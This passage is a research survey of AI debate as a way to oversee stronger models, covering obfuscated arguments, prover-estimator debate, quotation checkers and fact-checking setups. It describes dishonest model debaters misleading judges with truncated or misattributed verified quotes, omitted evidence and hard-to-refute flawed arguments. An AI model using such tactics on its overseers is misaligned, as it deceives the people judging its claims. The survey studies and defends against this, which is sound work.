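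More skilled debaters make this problem worse. If both debaters were clumsy and each revealed one of its own facts at random, the tax side would reveal the fact about the clerk only a third of the time. Otherwise, the judge would compare +1 with −2 and correctly pick the brother. Skilled debaters always lead with their best fact, so the judge gets it wrong every time. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found would therefore not carry over to a question like this one. Better debaters help the judge when the strongest few facts support the true answer, as they probably did for QuALITY questions that every careful reader had got right.

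The judge could try to estimate how much evidence it hasn't seen. If debaters reveal their strongest facts first, none of a debater's remaining facts can be stronger than the last one it showed. After two rounds in the example, two facts remain and neither can be worth more than 2, so the full total lies within 4 of the judge's log-odds. Kovařík and Carey derive this kind of bound, but here it is far too wide to settle the verdict. To calculate it, the judge also has to know how many relevant facts there are.

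They propose a simpler test: swap the speaking order and see whether the result changes. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This test would miss the problem in the Ines example because, when facts are independent, each side's best selection is the same whoever speaks first, so the judge would give the same wrong verdict in either order.

Other questions are hard to debate because the facts depend on one another. For example, the claim that a contract has no loopholes holds only if every one of its $K$ clauses has none. The honest debater has to go through all $K$ clauses, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey prove that $N$ rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, because the honest debater can reveal them all without the opponent's help. If the answer depends on $N+1$ facts, the error can be as large as possible.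 A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that look fatal but have an explanation, which the honest debater must spend a turn giving. Enough of these problems will use up the judge's patience before the debate reaches the main point.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters can get around some of these limits by summarising. The model defending the brother could say that three separate scenes show someone living in the hold, while the case for the tax rests mainly on one conversation. Its opponent must then accept this or name one of the scenes that doesn't show it. Kovařík and Carey left such high-level claims out of their model, but thought them critical to the success of debate. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, which also relies on them, Bob names the half where Alice's count is false.

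But Bob has to know which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described a case where he does not in *Debate update* (2020). Their team had tested debate with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules whenever they found a way to cheat. For instance, they used cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from using an ambiguous term and settling on its meaning later. They had no fix for one problem. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. The post calls this the "obfuscated argument" problem and treats it as a possible limit on debate.

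Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 technical steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the error. If he challenges a step at random, he has one chance in a thousand of hitting it. Otherwise the judge checks a sound step and concludes Alice was right. Alice may not know where the error is either, so asking her may not help.

The judge could reject long arguments that Bob doubts but cannot refute. Then any correct argument of 1,000 steps would also fail, since a dishonest Bob can always claim that it contains an error he can't find. The judge can't tell him from an honest Bob who doubts a flawed argument. More skill at judging tone or checking single claims would not help, because every step the judge looks at may be true.

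### Putting the burden on the prover

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. They note that obfuscation arose naturally in the earlier experiments with people, which suggests that training could lead debaters to obfuscate too. A previous protocol avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the full argument in a form that a person could check. That gives up debate's main attraction, which is that the judge only has to look at one small part of the argument.

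In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He does nothing else.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says that Bob's probability for it is too high, or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

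If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob wins, because Alice has to point to a mistake. In the thousand-step argument, Bob does not know which step is wrong, so he gives somewhat low probabilities to many of them. To beat him, Alice would have to identify a step where his probability is clearly unreasonable, but on average she cannot, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming, in which Alice has written a large change to a program. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code, but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice has to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even if Bob has some doubt about each test.

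"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. Soundness means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover does. The soundness proof works because the estimator, Bob, only has to fool the prover, Alice. He needs probabilities that she cannot tell apart from the true ones, and he can find them by repeatedly playing Alice's own strategy against itself. This only works if Alice's strategy is already fixed, so the proof assumes that she commits to it before Bob responds.

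The results cover questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgments. Completeness also requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not make a large difference to whether the main claim is true.

A long chain of necessary steps fails this condition. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct, and Bob rates each at 99.9%. If the steps are independent, his ratings give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, because $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. Alice cannot show that a rating is unreasonable when it is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she loses with a correct argument. Now suppose she has five independent tests, any three of which would be enough. If Bob rates each test at 90%, the chance that at least three hold is still 99%,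 so his doubts about individual tests do not defeat her argument.

The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is the right trade-off, since a judge should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise judgments fitting together exactly. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should push her toward it because she loses with unstable ones. But some true claims may have no stable argument that she can find, in which case a verdict against her means only that she has not proved her case.

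An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others), which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own and corrects the theorem.

In an online comment, Irving stressed that Alice must also know how to answer the subclaims correctly. A model that reaches the right answer by intuition and can't justify the steps would not qualify. He also thought experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, we can learn little about this problem from the good results on QuALITY, because a debater can usually settle a dispute about a story's plot by quoting a line.

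### When the judge is wrong about the last step

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person judging one small claim, and the proofs treat the answers to such claims as the standard of truth. But people make mistakes even about small claims. Rare, random mistakes would do limited damage, but a debater helps decide which claim the judge sees. A judge who is right about 99% of small claims could still be wrong most of the time if a skilled debater consistently steers the debate toward the other 1%.

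Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, call systematic human error a weak point of debate and discuss protocol changes that would partly reduce it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. On this account, a debate protocol cannot make up for a judge whose errors a debater can predict.

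Researchers disagree about whether these remaining problems are solvable in time. In August 2026, Irving publicly debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened with the view that superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. A pessimist like Yudkowsky can accept every theorem about debate and still doubt the assumption about the human judge, because a system far more capable than people may be very good at finding claims that human judges get wrong. The optimistic view depends on there being few such claims, or on a protocol that can detect when a debate is heading toward one.

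## Quotations checked against the source

A judge who hasn't read the story of Ines can't tell a real line from an invented one. The debater defending the tax could make up a scene in which Ines counts the money she saved, and its opponent could only reply that the story has no such scene. In their model of debate, Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge can catch such inventions. In experiments where the judge can't see the text, a simple program catches some of them by comparing each quotation with the source.

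### From a quoted line to a label

The tool that Khan and colleagues used works in five steps:

1. The debater puts a marker at each end of a passage it quotes.
2. A program strips the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
3. The program searches the story for exactly the same run of words.
4. If it finds them, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels the quotation unverified.
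5. The judge reads the labelled debate, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. A passage in ordinary quotation marks, without the markers, counts as unverified.

Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The debaters also saw the labels from earlier rounds, so they could point out that an opponent's quotation had not been verified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gave its judges almost the same instructions for questions about a hidden article.

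Suppose the story of Ines contains these two sentences:

> After supper she carried a second plate below, and came back without it.
>
> "I would lie to save the owners some tax," said Ines, "on the day the sea runs dry."

| Quotation in the debate | What the debater did | Result of the search | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she carried a second plate below, and came back without it" | Copied the words | The same 11 words are in the story | Verified |
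| "she carried a second plate below for the sick sailor" | Added four words | No match | Unverified |
| "I would lie to save the owners some tax" | Stopped halfway through the sentence | The same 9 words are in the story | Verified |

The program catches the invented sailor but passes the third quotation, which is cut so that a refusal reads as a confession. The other debater can correct this by quoting the whole sentence, which would also match the source. But it has to notice the cut and fit the correction, along with the rest of its argument, into 150 words per round.

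The search requires the words to match exactly but ignores punctuation. A quotation loses its "verified" label if an honest debater gets one word wrong or joins two real passages with an ellipsis. A dishonest debater can drop a question mark to present a question as a statement and still keep the label.

The tool also affects what debaters write. In best-of-N sampling, it labels the quotations in each draft before a second model picks the most convincing draft. That model has instructions to distrust unverified quotations, so it tends to pick drafts with real ones. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up more quotations.

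### Getting the judge to use the labels

Khan and colleagues took debates on 150 questions and changed which side's quotations were labelled unverified, leaving the quotations themselves unchanged. Under the original instructions, the model judge was about as accurate whichever side's quotations had the label. After they rewrote the instructions to be more explicit about the labels, accuracy was high when the false side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the truthful side's were.

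The rewritten instructions worked, but the judge now rejected the truthful side's quotations because of a label, even though they were as genuine as before. A judge that relies on the checker also repeats its mistakes, such as failing an honest quotation over one wrong word.

Khan and colleagues also report that model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations even after being told not to. An experimenter could prevent this by deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate, though a debater could still describe an invented scene in its own words.

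### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by comparing three versions of the debate, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and the judge. The debaters gave the judge only quotations, only arguments, or both, as in the standard version. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, and the order was the same in consultancy.

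Free argument helped the false side more because it made lying easier. If debaters don't have to quote, they can invent a consistent alternative plot, and a judge without the story can't check it. If they can only quote, the false side has to find real lines that favour a wrong answer, and there may not be many. Letting debaters both argue freely and quote restores some of the freedom to lie, since they can attach a false meaning or speaker to a real line.

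A debate with only quotations is close to the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which debaters revealed pixels but could not explain them. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read, and because these debates are closer to how people use language models.

Another reason to keep them is that a quotation can't easily show that something never happens in a story, or that three scenes point the same way. Of the debates that human judges got wrong in the main experiment, 26% had a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% had one that required large inferences beyond the text. (A debate could fall into both groups.) QuALITY is a favourable test for quotation-only debate, because readers agreed on the answers after reading a single text. A dispute about a long proof or a research project would depend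 more on explanation.

### Two null results and a positive one

Experiments with people had already given some evidence that quotations help more than arguments do. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to defend right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. The writers supported each answer with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three passages from the story. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They always had the full story on the screen and, depending on the round, saw nothing else, the selected passages, or both the passages and the arguments.

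For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The crowdworkers scored 68.0% on these questions with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The passages helped, but adding the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

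One possible explanation was that the two arguments never addressed each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added counter-arguments with their own passages, gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with passages alone, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant, so adding counter-arguments had not made the method helpful to judges.

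Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result on these questions in 2023. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation, which the judge saw highlighted. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, but the judges were always human.

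| Setting | Judge accuracy | New quoted characters per round, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 362 |
| Consultancy by a person | 74% | 402 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 127 |
| Consultancy by GPT-4 | 80% | 169 |

Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters and their sessions lasted longer, so judges saw more of the story in consultancy (5.8%) than in debate (3.5%). Judges were still more accurate in debate. Both formats had certified quotations, so debate's advantage must have come from something else, most likely the presence of an opponent. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, using only real quotations. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant.

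The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant ($p=0.04$). The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates and the participants changed over time. Debate brought no advantage when GPT-4 was the debater, partly because the model used quotations badly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Khan and colleagues later succeeded with model debaters, which suggests that better debaters or prompts could overcome this weakness.

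Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they succeeded where the earlier studies had not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect a reply, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also could not open the story, which was probably more important. In the 2022 experiments, judges could skim the text and may have learned more from it than from the arguments. Those null results therefore apply to debate as an aid for someone who can already consult the source, which is a harder test and in some ways a more realistic one.

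### What a match does not certify

A match shows that the quoted words appear in the source. The judge still has to decide whether they are relevant and whether they mean what the debater claims.

In one consultancy from Khan and colleagues' study, the consultant claimed that a man named Conners was angry because a senator had reprimanded him. The consultant quoted Conners scolding an employee for getting a senator's secretary drunk. The quotation was genuine and mentioned a senator, but it did not show a senator reprimanding Conners. The judge asked twice for a line that did, received only inferences, and correctly rejected the claim.

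Not every judge will be so careful, and the number of quotations can itself be persuasive. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that when workers also saw the arguments, each extra passage for an answer made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. Part of this effect may be justified, since an answer with more passages may have more support. But it also gives a debater a reason to add a weak quotation to a strong one.

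An accurate quotation can still mislead when its context is missing. One debate was about what a character named Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul tells the narrator that he is doing research for a meat business, and the narrator replies that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The false side quoted the narrator's reply word for word but attributed it to Paul, and the program verified the quotation. The truthful side objected twice but kept repeating Paul's line, which did not identify the speaker either. The judge narrowly chose the false answer, citing the highlighting and adding, "I trust their word in that quote really being Paul."

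The check confirmed only that the quoted words were in the source, but the judge took it to confirm who said them as well. The truthful side could probably have won by starting its quotation one sentence earlier, where the narrator puts his question to Paul and adds "I asked him". In another debate, the truthful side supplied the missing context. Its opponent had quoted an explanation of isotopes that was in the source, but claimed that a boy gave it to his friend on a hike. The truthful side quoted the friend's mother asking for that explanation and pointed out that this happened later, at dinner. The judge chose correctly with 85% confidence.

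Showing the surrounding text would help with this problem. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, clicking on a passage took the worker to its place in the story. An experimenter hiding most of the story could still reveal a sentence or two on either side of each quotation. That would expose the cut in Ines's sentence about the tax and show who was speaking in Tangier.

Checking quotations would not reveal evidence from elsewhere in the story. In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that he was using a false name and quoted several residents who did not recognise it, but left out a line about travelling for centuries between star systems, which shows that Gorka is a visitor from space. The judge asked directly about that possibility, got no useful answer, and leaned toward the false name with 55% confidence.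 All the quotations were accurate, but the omitted line would have settled the question. This is the problem of selected evidence in Kovařík and Carey's model.

Finally, a statement may be false even if it is quoted accurately. When Ines tells the harbour master that the hold contains only timber, the program will verify the line because she does say it, but readers know from the rest of the story that she is lying. In QuALITY, the story is at least the final authority on its own plot. A newspaper or a scientific paper can be wrong about the world, and a debater can quote its mistakes perfectly.

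### When the truthful side chooses a weak line

In many of the debates that judges got wrong, the truthful debater had good evidence but did not use it. Khan and colleagues examined every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and found that the truthful side had picked its quotations poorly in 67% of them. The story often contained a line that proved the answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater had overlooked it or had used up its word limit repeating an old quotation. None of these errors involved unverified quotations from the truthful side. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem with human debaters, who had missed important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

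Both groups see this as a reason for optimism, because better debaters should find better lines to quote. Michael and colleagues add that a dishonest debater would improve too, so the net effect needs testing. The tournament of model debaters supports the optimistic view for QuALITY, but not for questions where the most striking fact favours the false side.

A judge can also protect itself by refusing to decide on thin evidence. Samuel Bowman, who worked on several of these studies, proposed this in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023). He says that a judge should reach a confident verdict only after seeing fully satisfactory evidence for the answer. If one debater argues much better but never proves its case, the judge should stay at 50%. Many debates would then end without a verdict, which Bowman accepts so that the remaining verdicts can be trusted. Under this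 rule, the Tangier debate would count as unresolved, since the judge was only 55% confident.

The rule depends on judges knowing when they have seen enough. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. But in Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A misleading quotation labelled as verified may be especially likely to cause this false confidence.

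Bowman wants an opponent as well as a demanding judge. A single model could in principle present all the evidence for its answer and let the judge check it. But the judge would then have to catch every gap through their own reasoning, and Bowman does not want to rely on people being infallible.

### Cited sources

When a debate isn't about a single story, debaters have to draw on many documents, which may contradict each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. One copy of GPT-4o, an older model, argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing reference sources that the experimenters gave them. The study compared this with consultancy, in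 which a single adviser had the same kind of sources. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

The 68 human judges were evenly split between people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people sceptical of them. Each judged a claim before and after hearing the arguments.

| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
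|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| **All** | **63.2% → 70.1%** | **61.4% → 60.0%** |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. The single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptical group more accurate. For sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points between the two formats could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that debate is better comes mainly from the mainstream group.

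Among judges who began with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. For those with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%. The advisers used real sources to persuade the others to abandon a correct belief. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

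Since the experimenters supplied sources in both formats, the experiment measures the benefit of an opponent, not of citations. The results suggest that the opponent helped by presenting conflicting evidence, which a judge who sees only one side's references may not realise exists. Two models classified the persuasive strategies in the transcripts, and both identified the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, more often than any other strategy and more often than with a single adviser.

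Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with models. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7% of the time, about the same as the human judges. When GPT-4o played a person with the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% if they did not. Rahman and colleagues consider such judges promising, but the reason for the gain isn't clear, because a profile contains no evidence about the claims. GPT-4o may also have known some of the answers from its training, unlike a judge in a debate about obscure science fiction.

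### Papers, code and experiments

Other questions need other kinds of evidence. Bowman's talk describes debaters who can support a claim with links to scientific papers or with code that the judge can run to check whether it produces the promised output. Michael and colleagues suggest running programs in debates about software and proposing real-world experiments in debates about unsettled science. Khan and colleagues mention simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

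Running code can settle more than checking a quotation against its source. Suppose one debater says that a program sorts any list correctly and shows the judge three lists on which it does. The debater selected those examples, much as a debater selects quotations. But if the opponent supplies one list that the program gets wrong, the judge can run the program on it and reject the claim, no matter how many more examples the first debater offers. A single line from a story is rarely so decisive, because the other side can usually offer a different reading of it.

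The check still covers only what the judge runs. The program may have a fault even if the opponent can't find a list on which it fails, as in an obfuscated argument. Some knowledge also has no source that a program could check. A model may have learned a pattern from thousands of examples without being able to point to any document that states it. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may rely more on such knowledge, so checkable evidence could cover a shrinking share of what they know.

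Debates about stories can also teach us only so much because, as Bowman points out, a long enough debate will reveal the whole text. When the evidence for a question is spread over thousands of papers, a debate cannot reveal all of it. With only a quotation tool, the debaters choose the small part that the judge sees.

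## Evidence the judge obtains for itself

The judge in the debate about Tangier could have avoided the mistake by asking any reader of the story who was speaking. A quotation checker can't provide that information. Other designs give the judge another way to get the evidence, and they differ in who asks for it and who supplies it.

A judge can question the debaters. In their COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues told model judges to ask for specific evidence, probe inconsistencies and assess the credibility of cited sources. But both debaters had a stake in the verdict, and either could answer a hard question by citing another carefully chosen source. A judge can instead question a fact-checker that has read the source and takes no part in the debate, or it can search a document collection or the web itself. In most fact-checking systems, however, the judge receives only what the debaters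 find during the debate or what a program collects beforehand.

### A few questions to a fact-checker

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an experiment from April 2026, gave the judge a fact-checker and varied how many questions the judge could ask it. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three invented continents, and prepared 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, read the description and debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts of three rounds each.

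The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the transcript but not the description. Before deciding, it could ask a separate copy of the 70B model whether the description supported an assertion. This fact-checker had the description and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Questions allowed | Dishonest side's win rate, larger judge | Dishonest side's win rate, smaller judge |
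|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made about 30 mistakes in 318 debates when it could ask two questions, compared with 6 when it could ask none. It read the same transcripts each time, so the debates themselves can't explain the difference. For the smaller judge, the rise from 59 mistakes to 68 with one question could be chance, but the rise to 83 with two probably isn't.

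The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without questions but wrong when it could ask them. In about 60% of these cases, the larger judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest side, and the fact-checker had replied "no". One question was whether the text said that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description said that the Directorate had paid, but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed". A judge could easily take this to mean that the Directorate never paid, and conclude that an honest debater was lying. Separate questions about the payment and the dispute would have avoided the problem.

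In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge asked about a claim by the dishonest side that was true but irrelevant, and a "yes" convinced it that this side had the better case. This could happen in one of the debates, which was about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state, the Compact, relative to its rival, the Confederacy. It had strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest side stressed that the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes. If the judge checked that claim, the fact-checker could confirm it, but control of passes with little traffic doesn't show that the Confederacy gained.

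Under the log-odds rule in Kovařík and Carey's model, a reply should count only to the extent that it is more likely if one answer is correct than if the other is. If the Confederacy would hold the passes whichever answer were correct, "yes" is equally likely either way and the judge shouldn't change its estimate. The "no" about the penalty should also count for little, because the words "without dispute" made that reply likely even if the honest side was right. The judge gave both replies too much weight, perhaps because the debaters had written everything else it had to go on.

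The experiment is a weak guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The larger judge was already right in 98.1% of debates without asking anything, so checking could correct very few errors but could spoil many right answers. The perfect score with 20 questions rests on 39 debates. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, the judge would get all 39 right about one time in eight. The smaller judge couldn't be tested this way because it reached its limit on text length. The experimenter also considers the misleading "no" more a fault of the fact-checker than a deep problem with debate, and a better fact-checker might remove it.

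The debaters had also finished before the judge asked its questions, so the honest side could not explain a misleading reply. An obvious thing to try is another round of debate after the questions.

### Letting an opponent choose the check

In theory, a judge needs very few checks if the debaters tell it where to look. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any question of length $n$ that this kind of debate can settle, the number of lookups the judge needs grows only with $\log n$. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds only a fixed number of lookups. The judge only has to look up a step in the argument that Bob names and two related steps, then check a single logical operation.

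*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol with cross-examination that works in a similar way. One debater makes a series of claims about the steps of a computation, and the judge checks only a disputed claim against an outside source of answers. Whoever is right about that claim wins the debate.

In the experiment with invented worlds, the judge had to guess which claim mattered. An honest debater would have pointed the judge to the claim about lost toll revenue. But the proofs cover arguments in which one wrong step decides the outcome, and few disputes about politics or fiction have that form. The honest debater must also know which step is wrong, and it doesn't know this in an obfuscated argument.

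### Debaters who search between rounds

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two debaters a different search tool. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each search returns three documents. The debaters don't have assigned sides. In the first round, each searches for evidence on a claim and says whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. In later rounds, each reads the other's answer, rewrites its search query and answers again.

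Rewriting the query can turn up the missing fact. When the system checked a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in, the early searches returned figures for single seasons, and it judged the evidence insufficient. A later query for his career total returned 1,860.

The debate ends without a judge if both debaters agree and their answers pass a quality test. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds. It receives the claim, the history of the debate with the retrieved evidence, and each debater's average "stability score", which has two parts. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved documents support:

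$$F=\frac{\text{statements the documents support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}.$$

An answer with five statements, four of them supported, scores 0.8 for faithfulness. To measure relevance, a model writes questions that the answer could be answering, and a program calculates their average similarity to the original question. Answers must reach 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Using the scores this way raised accuracy on every benchmark, by up to 4.5 percentage points.

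Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims from each of four benchmarks: FEVER and FEVEROUS, whose claims come from Wikipedia; FaVIQ; and *AVeriTeC* (2023), which contains real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, averaged 47.0% alone, 52.9% in an earlier debate system without retrieval, 68.0% in one that retrieved documents once before the debate, and 71.0% in Tool-MAD. These systems differ in more than retrieval, so a second experiment, in which Jeong and colleagues changed only the debaters' tools, gives a cleaner comparison.

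| Tools | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Neither debater has one | 51.8% |
| One searches the web, the other has none | 55.1% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other has none | 61.1% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One searches each | 71.0% |

Two debaters without tools did about 5 points better than the model alone, and giving them two different tools added another 19. Most of the gain came from retrieval, and much of that from having two kinds of source. But the contribution of debate is uncertain, because Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single model that used both tools for three rounds. A single model with Wikipedia retrieval averaged only 44.0%, which they attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Small differences are also unreliable with only 200 claims. On FEVER, Tool-MAD scored 73%, with a 95% interval of 67% to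 79%, and the best earlier debate system scored 72%.

### One set of evidence for everyone

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DebateCV, a system in which no one searches for evidence during the debate. One debater affirms a claim and another attacks it, and both work from the same set of documents as the judge, called the moderator. An opponent therefore cannot add new facts, but it can point out one that everyone else has overlooked. In the paper's example, a leading single-model system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in cities because of a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved a recent source that gave 52%.

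Untrained moderators often didn't take a side. With retrieved evidence, an untrained Llama 3.1 moderator chose "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims to which that label didn't apply, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. He and colleagues suggest it was reluctant to contradict either debater.

To correct this, they ran debates on 3,068 claims with known verdicts. The moderator got 936 of them wrong. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote a justification leading from the debate to the correct verdict, and the researchers trained the moderator on the full set. A 2025 version added a second stage that taught the moderator to prefer the corrected justifications to its own mistaken ones. In that version, the rate of wrong "conflicting evidence" verdicts fell to 1.5%, and accuracy on *AVeriTeC* was as follows.

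| System | Evidence collected by people | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Vote of three GPT-4o copies | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Two GPT-4o copies cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate, untrained GPT-4o moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 alone | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate, trained Llama 3.1 moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

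Debate clearly beat a single GPT-4o, but it beat two cooperating copies by only about half a point. Evidence quality made a much larger difference. With the untrained GPT-4o moderator, accuracy was 18 points higher on evidence collected by people than on retrieved evidence. Retrieval is hard on this benchmark. *AVeriTeC* examined 20 claims by hand and found useful evidence in the Google results for only 9. Debate can't make up for missing documents, which also limited the panel that Ji tested.

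Training helped as much as better evidence did. With retrieved evidence, it raised the Llama moderator's accuracy from 53.4% to 72.0%, but a trained model without a debate reached 70.2%. The trained moderator was right about 65% of claims even with no evidence (last column), probably because it had learned what false claims tend to look like. That helps on a benchmark, but a judge that relies on it isn't deciding on evidence it can check.

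### Jurors who search

In the system of Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, the models that decide also do the searching. A "clerk" model splits a long answer into single factual claims. Three jurors with different roles, such as critic or news author, discuss each claim for two rounds, and a final model counts their votes. Ning and colleagues compared three rules for when jurors search:

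- **Optional search:** in the first round, each juror decides whether it needs to search.
- **Required search:** every juror must search before speaking in the first round.
- **Search after disagreement:** searching is optional at first. If the jurors agree, the discussion ends, and if they disagree, they must search before the second round.

The comparison tested MAD-Fact against two earlier systems, SAFE and FIRE, on five sets of claims. Each of the earlier systems uses a single model with search. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most false claims without flagging many true ones. With GPT-4o-mini and optional search, MAD-Fact averaged 0.68 on false claims, against 0.64 for SAFE and 0.63 for FIRE. With the stronger GPT-4o, MAD-Fact averaged 0.68 under all three rules and SAFE averaged 0.69. So the jury helped the weaker model, but the stronger one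 detected false claims about as well without it.

Ning and colleagues also tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, removing one part at a time. On one set of claims, the score for false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.64 without the second round of discussion and to 0.57 without search. On another, it fell from 0.67 to 0.61 and 0.48, respectively. Removing search lowered the score roughly two to three times as much as removing the second round of discussion, although these sets contained only 42 and 56 false claims.

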